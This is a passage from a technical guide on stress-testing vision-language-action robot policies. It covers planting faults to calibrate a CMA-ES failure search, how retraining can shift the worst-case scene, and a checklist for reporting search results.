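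The tester can plant faults to find out what the search would have caught. A small program around the policy makes it misbehave in a chosen region of Θ, for example by opening the gripper early when the lamp is low and the bowl is far to the left. Some faults should depend on one parameter and others on three. A search finds a fault more easily if it appears gradually near the edge of its region, so the tester should also include faults that appear suddenly. The tester then repeats the search for each fault with the original settings and counts how many faults the search finds.

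With only ten planted faults, the 95% interval for the search's detection rate extends down to 69% even if it finds all of them. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones. CMA-ES should also find clearly more of these faults than random sampling does with the same budget.

In mutation testing, software engineers plant faults in a program to check whether its tests catch them. No published search for VLA failures seems to have been calibrated this way. Zhou's study of Baidu Apollo did something similar by counting how many of the dangerous scenarios in a fixed grid each search found. A grid is feasible for four parameters but would have too many points to evaluate for 25.

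### After retraining

Retraining on the failures can make a different scene the worst one. Miyagi, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Min–Max Continuous Optimization Using CMA-ES with Worst-case Ranking Approximation*, give a simple function that illustrates this. Let x describe the policy and y the scene, both between −1 and 1, and let the loss be xy. When x = 0.1, the worst scene is y = 1, with a loss of 0.1. If retraining changes x to −0.1, the loss in that scene falls to −0.1, so the problem looks fixed. But the worst scene is now y = −1, where the loss is again 0.1. The same can happen with a robot policy, which is far more complicated, whenever fixing one weakness creates another. The retrained policy therefore needs a new search, with new seeds and the same budget as before.

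The old failures are still useful for checking that they stay fixed, but the comparison also needs fresh runs of the policy from before the training. In the example with 57 severe-looking scenes, the average failure rate is 80% in the log but would be about 40% in new runs of the unchanged policy. A tester who compares the log with runs after retraining would credit the training with this drop.

Retraining can also make a policy forget what it could do, but the results so far conflict. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions they predicted to be worst, and retrained one policy on batches with 80% old data and 20% new. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold under other backgrounds and lighting. It also improved in normal scenes. Training on Q-DEG's scenes lowered success in normal scenes by 2 to 7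 points, although it too included some original data. The policies trained on Q-DEG's scenes had started at 96 to 98%, with little room to improve, while Majumdar and colleagues' policy started at about 65%. The Q-DEG policies also learned from their own successful runs, whereas Majumdar and colleagues' policy learned from new demonstrations by a motion planner. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

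### What to report

A report of a failure search should state:

- the versions of the policy and simulator, and the physics and camera settings
- every test parameter, with its normal value and bounds, and what the search did with invalid scenes
- the exact score, including penalties and weights
- the optimiser's starting point, step size, population, repeats, restarts and seeds
- the total number of rollouts, including searches that the tester abandoned
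- what random sampling found with the same number of rollouts
- how many scenes the tester retested, and for each failure the count in fresh runs with a confidence interval
- the evidence that the task was possible and that the simulator worked correctly
- which parameters the failure depends on, and how far they can move before it disappears
- the results of all hardware trials, including those where the failure did not appear
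- whether each rate applies to one scene or to real use, and in the second case where p came from
- if the search found nothing, how many planted faults it recovered
- after retraining, the results in normal scenes, in the old failures and in a new search
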